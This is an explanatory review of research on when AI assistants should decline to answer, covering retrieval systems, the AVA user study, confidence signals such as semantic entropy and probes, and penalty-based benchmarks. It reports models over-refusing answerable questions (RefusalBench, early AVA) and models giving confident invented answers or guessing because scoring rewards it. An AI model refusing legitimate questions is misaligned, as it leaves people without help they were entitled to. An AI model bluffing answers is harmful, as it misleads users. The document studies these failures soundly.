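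The type of search also affects how often an assistant declines questions its sources can't answer. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) compared two systems after removing the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three collections. One combined keyword search with search by meaning, which nearly always returns something similar. The other had a model write strict keyword searches, which can return nothing. The keyword-only system declined 82.8% of the questions, against 76.7% for the combined system, and gave fewer unsupported answers. But an empty keyword search, like a missing index entry, doesn't prove that the sources lack the answer.

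Wrong refusals are also a problem. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) altered questions and passages so that they no longer supported an answer, for example by removing a chief executive's name or adding a contradictory figure. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the cases where it should have declined, but refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. The best model on single passages, Claude 4 Sonnet, refused correctly in 73.0% of the cases that called for a refusal, and the best on multiple documents did so in 47.4%. A refusal counted as correct only if it also gave the right reason, so these figures understate how often the models declined.

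Training can shift the trade-off between recognising gaps and answering questions, but it doesn't remove it. In the *Minecraft* test, one small model trained to abstain recognised 89.3% of the gaps, compared with 35.7% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) found that three commercial retrieval products were right 97% to 98% of the time when they answered but declined between 0.2% and 11.1% of questions, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would miss how much they differ.

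Some replies decline a question and then answer it anyway. *MARO* (2026), which tests question answering on Korean policy reports, counts these replies as a separate group.

### An assistant for development research

These tests of models don't show how people react when an assistant keeps declining to answer. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from actual use of AVA, a research assistant built on World Bank reports. The researchers followed more than 2,200 users, most of them outside the World Bank, in 116 countries between May and August 2025. They analysed the users' queries, ran surveys and interviewed 20 people.

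AVA retrieves passages and drafts an answer. A separate model then measures what share of the draft's claims the reports directly support and how far different sources agree. If either score is too low, or there is too little evidence for a full explanation, AVA declines to answer, explains what is missing and suggests other ways to ask. When it does answer, it links its claims to pages in the reports.

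At first AVA had about 50 reports and declined between 40% and 70% of queries. On 9 July the collection grew to more than 4,000 reports, and the refusal rate fell below 10% and stayed there. The threshold for declining had not changed, so most of the drop probably reflects better coverage. But a larger collection also contains more passages that nearly answer a question, and the study doesn't report how many of AVA's answers or refusals were correct. Interviewees said they had found no mismatches between claims and sources, but they checked only some claims, usually those that were surprising or contained a number.

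Most interviewees preferred AVA to say it didn't know rather than guess, but they used that response differently. One said that "I don't know" was "half of the answer", because it pointed to a gap in the research. Another kept rewording the question until AVA answered. Two saw the refusals as a weakness of the system, and one of them said that if AVA kept declining, "I'm just going to go and use Google."

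The study probably overrepresents people who liked AVA, since the interviewees were volunteers and 73% of all users never returned for a second session. Karnatak and colleagues can't say how many left because AVA had declined their questions, but some interviewees reported switching to other tools after repeated refusals. In the surveys, 82% of 118 users agreed that AVA's answers were accurate and trustworthy. However, the researchers found no significant difference in how much working time AI saved between people randomly given access and people still on the waiting list.

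### Not found, not there and not known

The user who took a refusal as a sign of a research gap may have been mistaken. AVA refused because it found too little support in World Bank reports, but a university or another development bank might have studied the question thoroughly. A specialist can take this into account, but a student might abandon a good search or report a gap that doesn't exist.

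Models also treat things missing from their sources as things that don't exist. One of the *Minecraft* questions asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The game gained this item after the cutoff date, and the answer was four. One model correctly said that its passages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Another replied that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and would provide no points. Thakur and colleagues call this mistake a *premise denial* and count it as a failure. When models had no documents, switching on extended reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in 8 of 13 models, and most of the lost abstentions became premise denials. The instructions didn't warn the models that the game might have newer items, and such a warning might have helped.

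Even "not in these sources" can be too strong, because the search can miss relevant passages. In the *Minecraft* test, it failed to return the passage containing the answer for 9% of the answerable questions. Suppose an assistant's documents answer 80 of the 100 questions it receives, and it declines whenever the search doesn't return the answer. At the same miss rate, it will correctly decline 20 questions and wrongly decline about seven. If it says "our documents don't cover this" each time, about a quarter of those statements will be false. It could avoid this error by saying "I couldn't find this in our documents", which would be true every time.

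An assistant can say more than that it found nothing when its source is complete. If a railway's timetable lists every train and shows none at 3 a.m., the railway's assistant can say that no train is scheduled then. If the company's notices don't mention a strike, the assistant can say only that it found no notice, because the company may not have posted one yet. The software can't tell from the documents alone which sources are complete, so somebody at the company has to record which ones are, for what subjects and up to what date.

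## Detecting missing knowledge in an open-ended model

If an assistant answers only from a company's documents, software can search them before each reply. A general assistant can also answer from what its language model retained from training, and nobody has a searchable list of what that includes. If the assistant names the builder of a village organ, the name may come from a parish history in the training data, or the model may have made it up. To tell these cases apart, the assistant's maker needs a confidence signal. Some signals add almost no computation and others multiply the computation for a reply by ten, but all of them miss some errors.

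### When a model counts as knowing a fact

A model may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts facts into four groups: those a model gets right in every wording tested, those it gets right only in some, those that people know but the model always gets wrong, and those that nobody knows. An earlier scheme, in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024), puts everything the model can't answer in any wording in one group. Separating the last two groups is useful because documents can supply a fact that the model lacks but not one that nobody knows. If the answer depends on the wording, a clearer question may be enough.

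In practice, tests can't separate known facts from missing ones exactly. Testers can't try every wording, so a model may be able to give a seemingly missing fact in response to a better question. A right answer can also be luck. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) credits Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a number between 1 and 100 that is composite (has factors other than 1 and itself). A model that picks a number in that range at random will be right about three-quarters of the time.

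Letting a model reason for longer rarely makes up for missing knowledge. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) mapped what five open models knew, partly with little-known facts from Arabic sources. The models wrote up to twice as much reasoning about facts they didn't know as about facts they did, but reasoning raised the share of facts they knew by only a few percentage points. Unusually long reasoning might be a rough sign that a model doesn't know the answer.

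### Token probabilities

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a word or part of a word, and computes a probability for each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36. Every extra token lowers the product, so developers usually correct for length by taking the *n*th root:

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

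For the three tokens, this gives 0.71.

The model computes these probabilities anyway, so using them takes almost no extra computation, but some commercial models don't provide them. In that case, the assistant's maker can have a second, open model read the answer and compute its own probabilities. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this measures the second model's uncertainty rather than the first model's.

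The main weakness of token probabilities is that they mix doubt about the fact with doubt about the wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" share the probability between them, so each can look doubtful even if the model would never name another city. A simpler measure, the length of the reply, may work nearly as well. According to *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), earlier work found it to be a surprisingly competitive predictor of errors.

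The training that turns a model into an assistant can make its probabilities too extreme. Kadavath and colleagues saw this in models trained to produce replies that people prefer. They largely corrected it on three tests by dividing the model's internal scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities. If the scores of two options differ by 4, this lowers the probability of the likelier one from 98% to 83%. The same option remains the likelier one, so the correction improves calibration without making the answers more accurate.

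### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to show the model its own answer and ask it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. This works with any model and requires only a short extra reply, but the result depends heavily on how the maker asks.

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models factual and mathematical questions. They asked for confidence as a number, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. If the three measures captured the same thing, they would rank the questions similarly, but the highest correlation between any two was 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings.

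When the models were allowed to pass, a right answer scored one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass scored zero. Answering therefore gains points on average whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so a model that is 90% sure should always answer. The models stated a confidence of 90% or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, but in about 27% of those cases they passed when given the choice.

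Stated confidence can also look better than it is. On 842 questions that allowed a direct comparison, the models were right 28% of the time. The researchers adjusted both stated confidence and agreement between repeated answers to match past results. Stated confidence then had about half the calibration error of agreement, mostly because it stayed close to the average accuracy. But agreement was twice as good on a measure of how well a signal separates questions with high and low accuracy.

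These models are small, but a model trained specifically for forecasting was also overconfident. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model's predictions came true 70% of the time when made with 93% confidence, and 44% when made with 75% confidence.

Models may express uncertainty more accurately in words than in numbers. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested the model Qwen3-4B on 450 short stories about an object hidden in one of three boxes. In 300 of them, the clues didn't settle whether the object was in the box named in the question. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of these when it could choose between words such as "is" and "might", 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The last figure may be too high, because a 5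 could mean that the model was sure the clues left the question open. The stories also test reasoning from clues rather than recall of facts.

### The model's estimate that it knows

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic developed two ways for a model to assess itself without writing a confidence level. In one, *P(True)*, the model answers a question, then receives the question and its proposed answer again with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability it gives to "(A)" serves as its confidence score. This method requires one more short request and access to that probability.

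Without examples, their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, usually estimated a chance near 50% that its answer was correct. Its estimates became reasonably calibrated after it saw 20 worked examples. Showing it five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, especially on short questions. However, when the researchers replaced an option in a multiple-choice test with "none of the above", the model chose that option too rarely, so giving a model a way to reject every answer doesn't ensure that it will do so when it should.

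A P(True) score can also be slow to change. In *Not One Belief* (2026), the score did well at ranking right answers above wrong ones during a conversation, but it hardly changed when a user repeated the question or agreed with the answer. It changed mainly when the user proposed a different answer.

*P(IK)*, the probability that "I know", estimates how likely the model is to answer a question correctly before it has tried. To train the model to make this estimate, researchers had it answer each training question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data. They then trained the model, with a small added component, to predict the label from the question alone. Estimating P(IK) takes little compute, but the training requires questions with known answers and access to the model's internals.

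When trained only on trivia, P(IK) had an AUC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.69 on writing Python code and 0.61 on predicting the last word of a passage. Adding examples of those two tasks to the training raised their scores to 0.88 and 0.85. P(IK) was often poorly calibrated on new tasks, even where it still ranked questions well. A developer would have to train such a signal on the kinds of questions users ask and retrain it when those change.

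P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document that contained the answer, which is useful for an assistant with retrieval. The score seems to reflect both how hard a question is for any model and what the particular model knows. When the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different data, each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's.

### Semantic entropy

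Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group the answers by meaning so that different wordings of the same fact count as agreement.

Suppose a model answers the question about the village organ ten times. A second model compares the answers in pairs. It puts two answers in the same group only if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Smith" and "Smith built it" belong together. Seven answers name one builder, two name another and one names a third. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is

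*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ = 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.80 nats.

A *nat* is the unit of entropy when the calculation uses natural logarithms. Ten answers that each name a different builder would give 2.30 nats, and ten that name the same builder would give 0, even if all ten were wrong. Simple agreement, the share of answers in the largest group, is 70% in the example. If the other three answers all named a second builder, agreement would still be 70%, but entropy would fall to 0.61 nats because the answers would contain only two names.

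This simplest version counts answers and needs no access to the model's probabilities. The main version weights each group by the probabilities of its answers, but the two performed similarly. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers. P(True) and entropy without grouping both scored about 0.70, and a classifier that predicted errors from the model's internal activations scored 0.69. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are now old.

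The method takes a lot of computation. Besides the ten extra answers, it needs 18 checks of whether one answer implies another if all ten agree, and up to 90 if all differ. Long replies take even more. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes an Oxford team's method that uses less computation by estimating the entropy from the model's internal activations instead of sampling.

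Grouping can fail too. When Llama 2 gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method put the answers in different groups and wrongly measured this as uncertainty. A question with many right answers causes the same problem, because ten different composite numbers would score 2.30 nats, the same as ten different invented organ builders.

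### Probes that read internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on these numbers, for example to predict whether the answer will be right. Like P(IK), it adds almost no computation to a reply but needs training examples and access to the model's internals. In the forecasting study, a probe separated right predictions from wrong ones about as well as the model's stated confidence did, with half the calibration error.

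A probe may be responding to something simpler than missing knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict, before the model began to answer, whether ten sampled answers would disagree. For factual questions, the probes usually began to succeed at the first or second layer. But in 9 of 11 tests on these questions, the probe at its first successful layer did no better than a program that only counted words in the question. Both may have learned which subjects were difficult for the model. Probes at later layers did better than the word counter in all 11 tests, though this comparison favours the probe because it uses the best of 21 layers, picked after the results were known.

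What a probe learns also depends on its training labels. A probe trained to predict disagreement among a model's repeated answers to the same question will probably give a low warning score to a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

### Familiar names and missing facts

Researchers can also look for the internal process that leads a model to decline to answer. In 2025, Anthropic studied this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku using *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. It found that features for being unable to answer were active by default when a user asked the assistant a question. Features for familiar names or topics suppressed them, which allowed the model to answer.

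When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude declined to answer, which is its default when it doesn't recognize a name. When asked about Michael Jordan, features that respond to familiar names suppressed this default, and Claude answered "basketball". To test this explanation, the researchers artificially strengthened the "known answer" features while Claude processed the question about Batkin. Claude then named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess.

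This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. Claude declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. It did answer for Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, but named a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. The familiar-name features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them enough made the model decline.

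If other models work similarly, an assistant could be more likely to invent an answer about a minor repair to the organ of Notre-Dame than about the organ of an unknown village. An auditor should therefore include obscure questions about famous subjects, because testing only obscure subjects might underestimate how often the assistant invents answers.

The evidence covers one older model and a few prompts. The researchers often had to change features by much more than those features vary naturally. Activating the unfamiliar-name features also didn't make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan. The mechanism they found is probably only part of the explanation.

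Mazzaccara and colleagues found nearly the opposite in Qwen3-4B, which defaulted to certainty. A broad set of features produced certainty and was active whether or not the clues settled the question, so the model expressed doubt only when a small set of uncertainty features overrode them. Suppressing the 20 most important uncertainty features cut correct expressions of doubt from 99% to zero, while suppressing the 20 most important certainty features changed nothing.

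Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 wrongly certain replies when the model answered in words, 30 of 82 when it could say "I don't know", and only 1 of 241 when it gave a numerical rating. The researchers strengthened the features only in cases they already knew were wrong, so an assistant couldn't yet use this method. The two models' defaults don't necessarily conflict, since Claude had to recall facts about a person while Qwen had to draw a conclusion from a story. But they suggest that a developer can't assume that one model handles uncertainty the way another does.

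### Unsolvable problems that models still answer

An internal sign of trouble doesn't always affect the reply. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five open *reasoning models*, which write out their working before they answer. The test used mathematics problems that lacked a necessary fact or had some other flaw. One problem used an operation without defining it. The instructions told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable, but the weakest model did so 17% of the time and the best 54%.

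In some failures, the model gave a complete solution based on invented details, such as a delivery charge that wasn't in the problem. In others, it kept trying new approaches until it reached the length limit, sometimes after writing that information was missing. When the researchers interrupted these long attempts and asked for an answer, the model could reply "I don't know" in more than half of cases.

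The researchers also trained probes on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems. The probes got better at telling the two apart as the models reasoned, and by the end most were right more than 80% of the time. The models' activations therefore contained information about the flaw that often didn't appear in their answers. The chatbots in the Stanford audit showed a similar gap when they noted in their reasoning that a premise was false but still gave a wrong answer.

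"Knowingly" in the paper's title is too strong. A probe shows that a classifier can extract the information, not that the model uses it. The models could often explain the flaw when interrupted, but the researchers had asked them why the problem was unanswerable, which told them that it was.

Liu and colleagues could still use the signal. They monitored it while the model reasoned and steered the model towards declining when the signal indicated a flaw in the problem. Correct abstention rose from 17% to 61% for the weakest model and from 54% to 78% for the best, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by only one or two percentage points. However, half the training problems were unsolvable. Unsolvable problems would probably be much rarer in ordinary use, so most of the warnings could be false alarms, as with the bank's out-of-scope detector.

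### Wavering and consistent errors

Semantic entropy detects *wavering errors*, where the model gives a different answer each time, but not *consistent errors*, where it repeats the same wrong answer, perhaps because it learned a common misconception. Farquhar acknowledged this in a University of Oxford (2024) announcement, warning that the most dangerous failures are "confident and systematic".

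Papers use the term "confabulations" for different kinds of error. Farquhar and colleagues use it for wavering errors, but *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for errors that recur in every wording of a question. Repeating a question is also a different test from rewording it. A model might give the same wrong answer ten times to one wording and the right answer to another, so spreading the ten attempts over several wordings should catch some errors that repetition misses.

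The frequency of consistent errors depends on the model and the test. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), about 12% of Llama 3's hallucinations on short factual questions were identical across all ten answers. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that the frequency of such errors stays the same or increases as models grow, and that four common types of detector all had trouble detecting them.

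*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) describes the largest test of agreement, which used harder questions. In a graduate computing course, 53 participants collected 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models by asking each question 50 times. They chose from four-option graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics problems. On the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The majority answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so about seven in ten of these errors came with at least 80% agreement. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which was slightly more accurate overall, the share was just under half.

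Ding found a similar pattern in a smaller test of Claude models, which answered 48 science questions ten times each. Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.6 on its own high-agreement questions. Newer versions have replaced these models, and the multiple-choice format probably inflated agreement. When Ding put the options in two new orders, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer in both for only 35% of questions, so some of its consistency came from favoring certain positions in the list. The answer key also seemed to be wrong for a few questions.

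Asking a different model helps only if it makes different errors. On 15 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option ten times, about twice as often as expected by chance. Models also lack many of the same facts. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, when at least one of two models didn't know a fact, neither knew it 75% to 91% of the time. Much of that overlap is expected when models know few of the facts. If each model knew a random tenth, the figure would be 82%. Still, a second model seldom fills the gap, although the two may invent different answers, which would reveal it.

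Combining signals can work better than relying on one. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that token probabilities and disagreement in meaning catch different failures, though errors the model makes consistently and confidently remain hard to find. *BEACON* (2026) combines semantic entropy with 30 other measures and reached an AUC of 0.82 in its best run, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy alone.

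The table is a rough guide to what each signal can detect. Most of the evidence comes from small or older models, so a maker should test the signals on the model it uses.

| Signal | What it needs | Extra cost per reply | Wavering errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Access to the probabilities | Almost none | Catches some, but confuses wording with fact | Catches a few |
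| Stated confidence | No special access | One short reply | Catches some, depending on how the maker asks | Misses most |
| P(True) | One token's probability, preferably with worked examples | One short request | Catches some | Catches a few |
| P(IK) and other probes | Internal access and labelled questions | Almost none | Catches many on familiar kinds of question | Catches some if the training labels mark them as errors |
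| Agreement and semantic entropy | No special access | Usually five to ten replies, plus comparisons for entropy | Catches most | Misses them |

To find out which kind of error matters more, a company can take the questions the assistant got wrong in its audit, ask each one ten more times and count how often the assistant repeats the same wrong answer. If the answers to most questions vary, repeated sampling may be worth the cost, at least for questions where a mistake would do serious harm. If the assistant mostly repeats its wrong answers, more sampling won't help, and the company needs to compare the answers with an outside source, such as a document or an expert. The company decides separately how strong a signal must be before the assistant declines, because that depends on the harm done by wrong answers and needless refusals.

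## Deciding when to withhold an answer

A confidence signal might indicate a 60% chance that an assistant has correctly identified who built an organ. Whether the assistant should give the name depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Someone writing a quiz may be glad of a probable answer, but a restorer about to order matching parts would be better off with none. The assistant's maker therefore has to decide how heavily to weigh mistakes when choosing between answering and abstaining.

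### How the cost of a mistake sets the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, giving it earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is positive only if *p* is greater than the threshold *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). A maker that wants answers only when confidence exceeds *t* should therefore set the penalty *L* at *t*/(1 − *t*).

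For the organ builder, *p* is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the penalty is 1 and naming the builder scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.2 points on average, so the assistant should answer. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 and the same answer scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it should abstain. The penalty rises steeply as the threshold approaches 1, reaching 9 at a threshold of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99.

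Abstaining can be worth more or less than zero. It might be worth half a point if the railway's assistant can pass the passenger to staff who know the answer, and minus half a point if the station is closed and the passenger gives up. When abstaining is worth *a* points, the threshold becomes (*L* + *a*)/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 87.5% while staff are on duty and 62.5% when they have gone home.

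The rule also assumes that the confidence signal is well calibrated, and often it isn't. A company can avoid relying on this assumption by grouping its audit questions by confidence and counting the points in each group. The figures below are invented.

| Assistant's confidence | Questions | Right | Wrong | Points, penalty 1 | Points, penalty 3 | Points, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 40 | 39 | 1 | +38 | +36 | +30 |
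| 85–95% | 25 | 20 | 5 | +15 | +5 | −25 |
| 70–85% | 20 | 12 | 8 | +4 | −12 | −60 |
| Below 70% | 15 | 5 | 10 | −5 | −25 | −85 |

The assistant should answer questions in any group with a positive total, which with a penalty of 3 means the top two groups. If the company had trusted the confidence figures and set the threshold at 75%, the assistant would also have answered much of the third group, where only 60% of its answers are right. A real test needs more questions, because the margin of error for a group of 20 is about 22 percentage points.

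With the threshold at 85%, the assistant declines 35 questions, including 17 it would have answered correctly (over-refusals). Lowering the threshold enough to answer those 17 would also let through 18 wrong answers. Reducing both over-refusals and wrong answers would require a better confidence signal.

### Tests that reward a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". The confidence threshold for answering is therefore zero, and a model gains by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring is a large part of why hallucinations persist.

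Their account starts with *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a very large amount of text. A model can learn spelling and grammar because they follow patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, prove under simplified conditions that if a model's probabilities match its training text, its error rate on arbitrary facts like birthdays will be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

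The result builds on Alan Turing's idea that the number of things seen only once in a sample indicates how much remains unseen. A fact about a village organ builder who is mentioned in a single parish history is probably one of those seen only once.

This applies to a model straight after pretraining. Later training can teach it to decline, and a program that looked up answers to a fixed set of questions and declined all others would never hallucinate, much like Wu's structural abstention. Kalai and colleagues attribute the hallucinations that remain after later training to the tests used to evaluate models. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, on which an admission of ignorance might get 3 or 4 and a fair answer with some made-up facts 5 or 6.

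Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked two OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions from a test called SimpleQA. Each model got the questions once in the ordinary way and once with an instruction to guess if unsure.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
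| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

GPT-5-mini had lower ordinary accuracy than o4-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. Its lower accuracy in the ordinary test therefore came from declining more often, not from being less able to answer correctly.

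### How much the tests explain

The argument proves that guessing raises scores, but it doesn't measure how much those scores shape the models. Neither paper compares a model trained under ordinary grading with an identical one trained with a penalty for errors, which would be the direct test. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though GPT-5-mini is less accurate on SimpleQA, so a developer can accept a lower accuracy score.

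Another explanation is that developers often train models on people's ratings of replies. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model trained on such ratings would learn to sound certain even if every public test gave credit for abstaining, so changing the tests might remove only part of the problem.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. Abstaining can prevent errors the model is unsure about, but it doesn't help with consistent errors. A model that is 95% confident in a wrong answer will still give it when the scoring awards 1 point for a correct answer, deducts 9 for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining.

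### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose including the scoring rule in each test question, which they call an *open rubric*. The rule might be that a wrong answer loses a point and that the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3, which is the value used in the 2026 paper.

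In February 2026, the researchers tested four models on SimpleQA using open rubrics combined with a consistency check, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree and abstains if they don't. The table shows average points per question when a wrong answer loses one point.

| Model | Ordinary question | Penalty stated | Consistency check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
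| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model, and it helped Grok 4 about as much as the consistency check did, which needs two answers and a comparison. But on ordinary questions the check lowered the share of right answers for all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini, so a developer that looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check.

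The models also declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. A maker can't write "be 90% sure" in an assistant's instructions and assume the model will follow it.

Kalai and colleagues report that their remedy beat the plain model at every penalty, including zero. That claim combines two methods, because with no penalty the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. They also acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to abstain when a test states the penalty but still guess when a passenger asks about a train. A company can include the penalty in the standing instructions sent with each request, but it should then audit the assistant with questions worded the way users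 would ask them.

### Measuring knowledge and abstention separately

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test that penalises wrong answers. It was built at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models work without search or other tools and are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the question asks for a value to one decimal place and the answer is 24.8, "25" is partly correct.

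With *c* correct, *p* partly correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions, the test reports three measures:

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

The net score uses a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The hallucination rate leaves out questions the model got right, so it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one.

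In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, with slightly lower accuracy, 36%. Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that a program that declined every question, scoring zero, would have come fourth.

Scores have risen a lot since then, but the most accurate model still isn't the one with the best net score. In an earlier 2026 version of the leaderboard, GPT-5.5 ranked first for accuracy, at 57%, but third for net score, at 20. By November 2026, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, while Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were not in the top three on any measure, though Artificial Analysis may not have added them yet.

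The published figures are enough to work out how the two leaders differ. Fable was right on 68% of the questions, and its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was 46, so it must have been wrong on 22%. That is 69% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 11% for Carbon. Carbon's net score was 54, so if it was right on *x*% of the questions, *x* − 0.11 × (100 − *x*) = 54. This gives about 59% right and 5% wrong.

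The table applies different penalties to those results. The figures are rounded, so Carbon's first three don't add up to exactly 100.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score, no penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 45 | 18 |

Fable answers more questions correctly, but Carbon is far better at declining when it doesn't have the answer. Fable is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. These comparisons assume that neither model would change its behaviour, although Fable would probably decline more often if told that a mistake would lose nine points. The questions are deliberately hard, so both models will probably be wrong less often in ordinary use.

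### Reading a hallucination rate

Fable gave about 22 wrong answers for every 68 right ones, so roughly one in four of its answers was wrong. Its hallucination rate of 69% is not the percentage of its answers that were false.

The rate can also make a good model look worse than a poor one. A model that got 90 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%, because it never declined. A model that got 10 right, got 45 wrong and declined the other 45 would have a rate of 50%, although its answers would be nearly useless. Before version 1.1, the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably knows few of the answers and declines nearly all the rest.

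A new model can therefore have a better net score but a higher hallucination rate than the one it replaces. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Opus 5 must have gained more right answers than wrong ones, but it is also more likely to give a false answer to a question it can't answer correctly.

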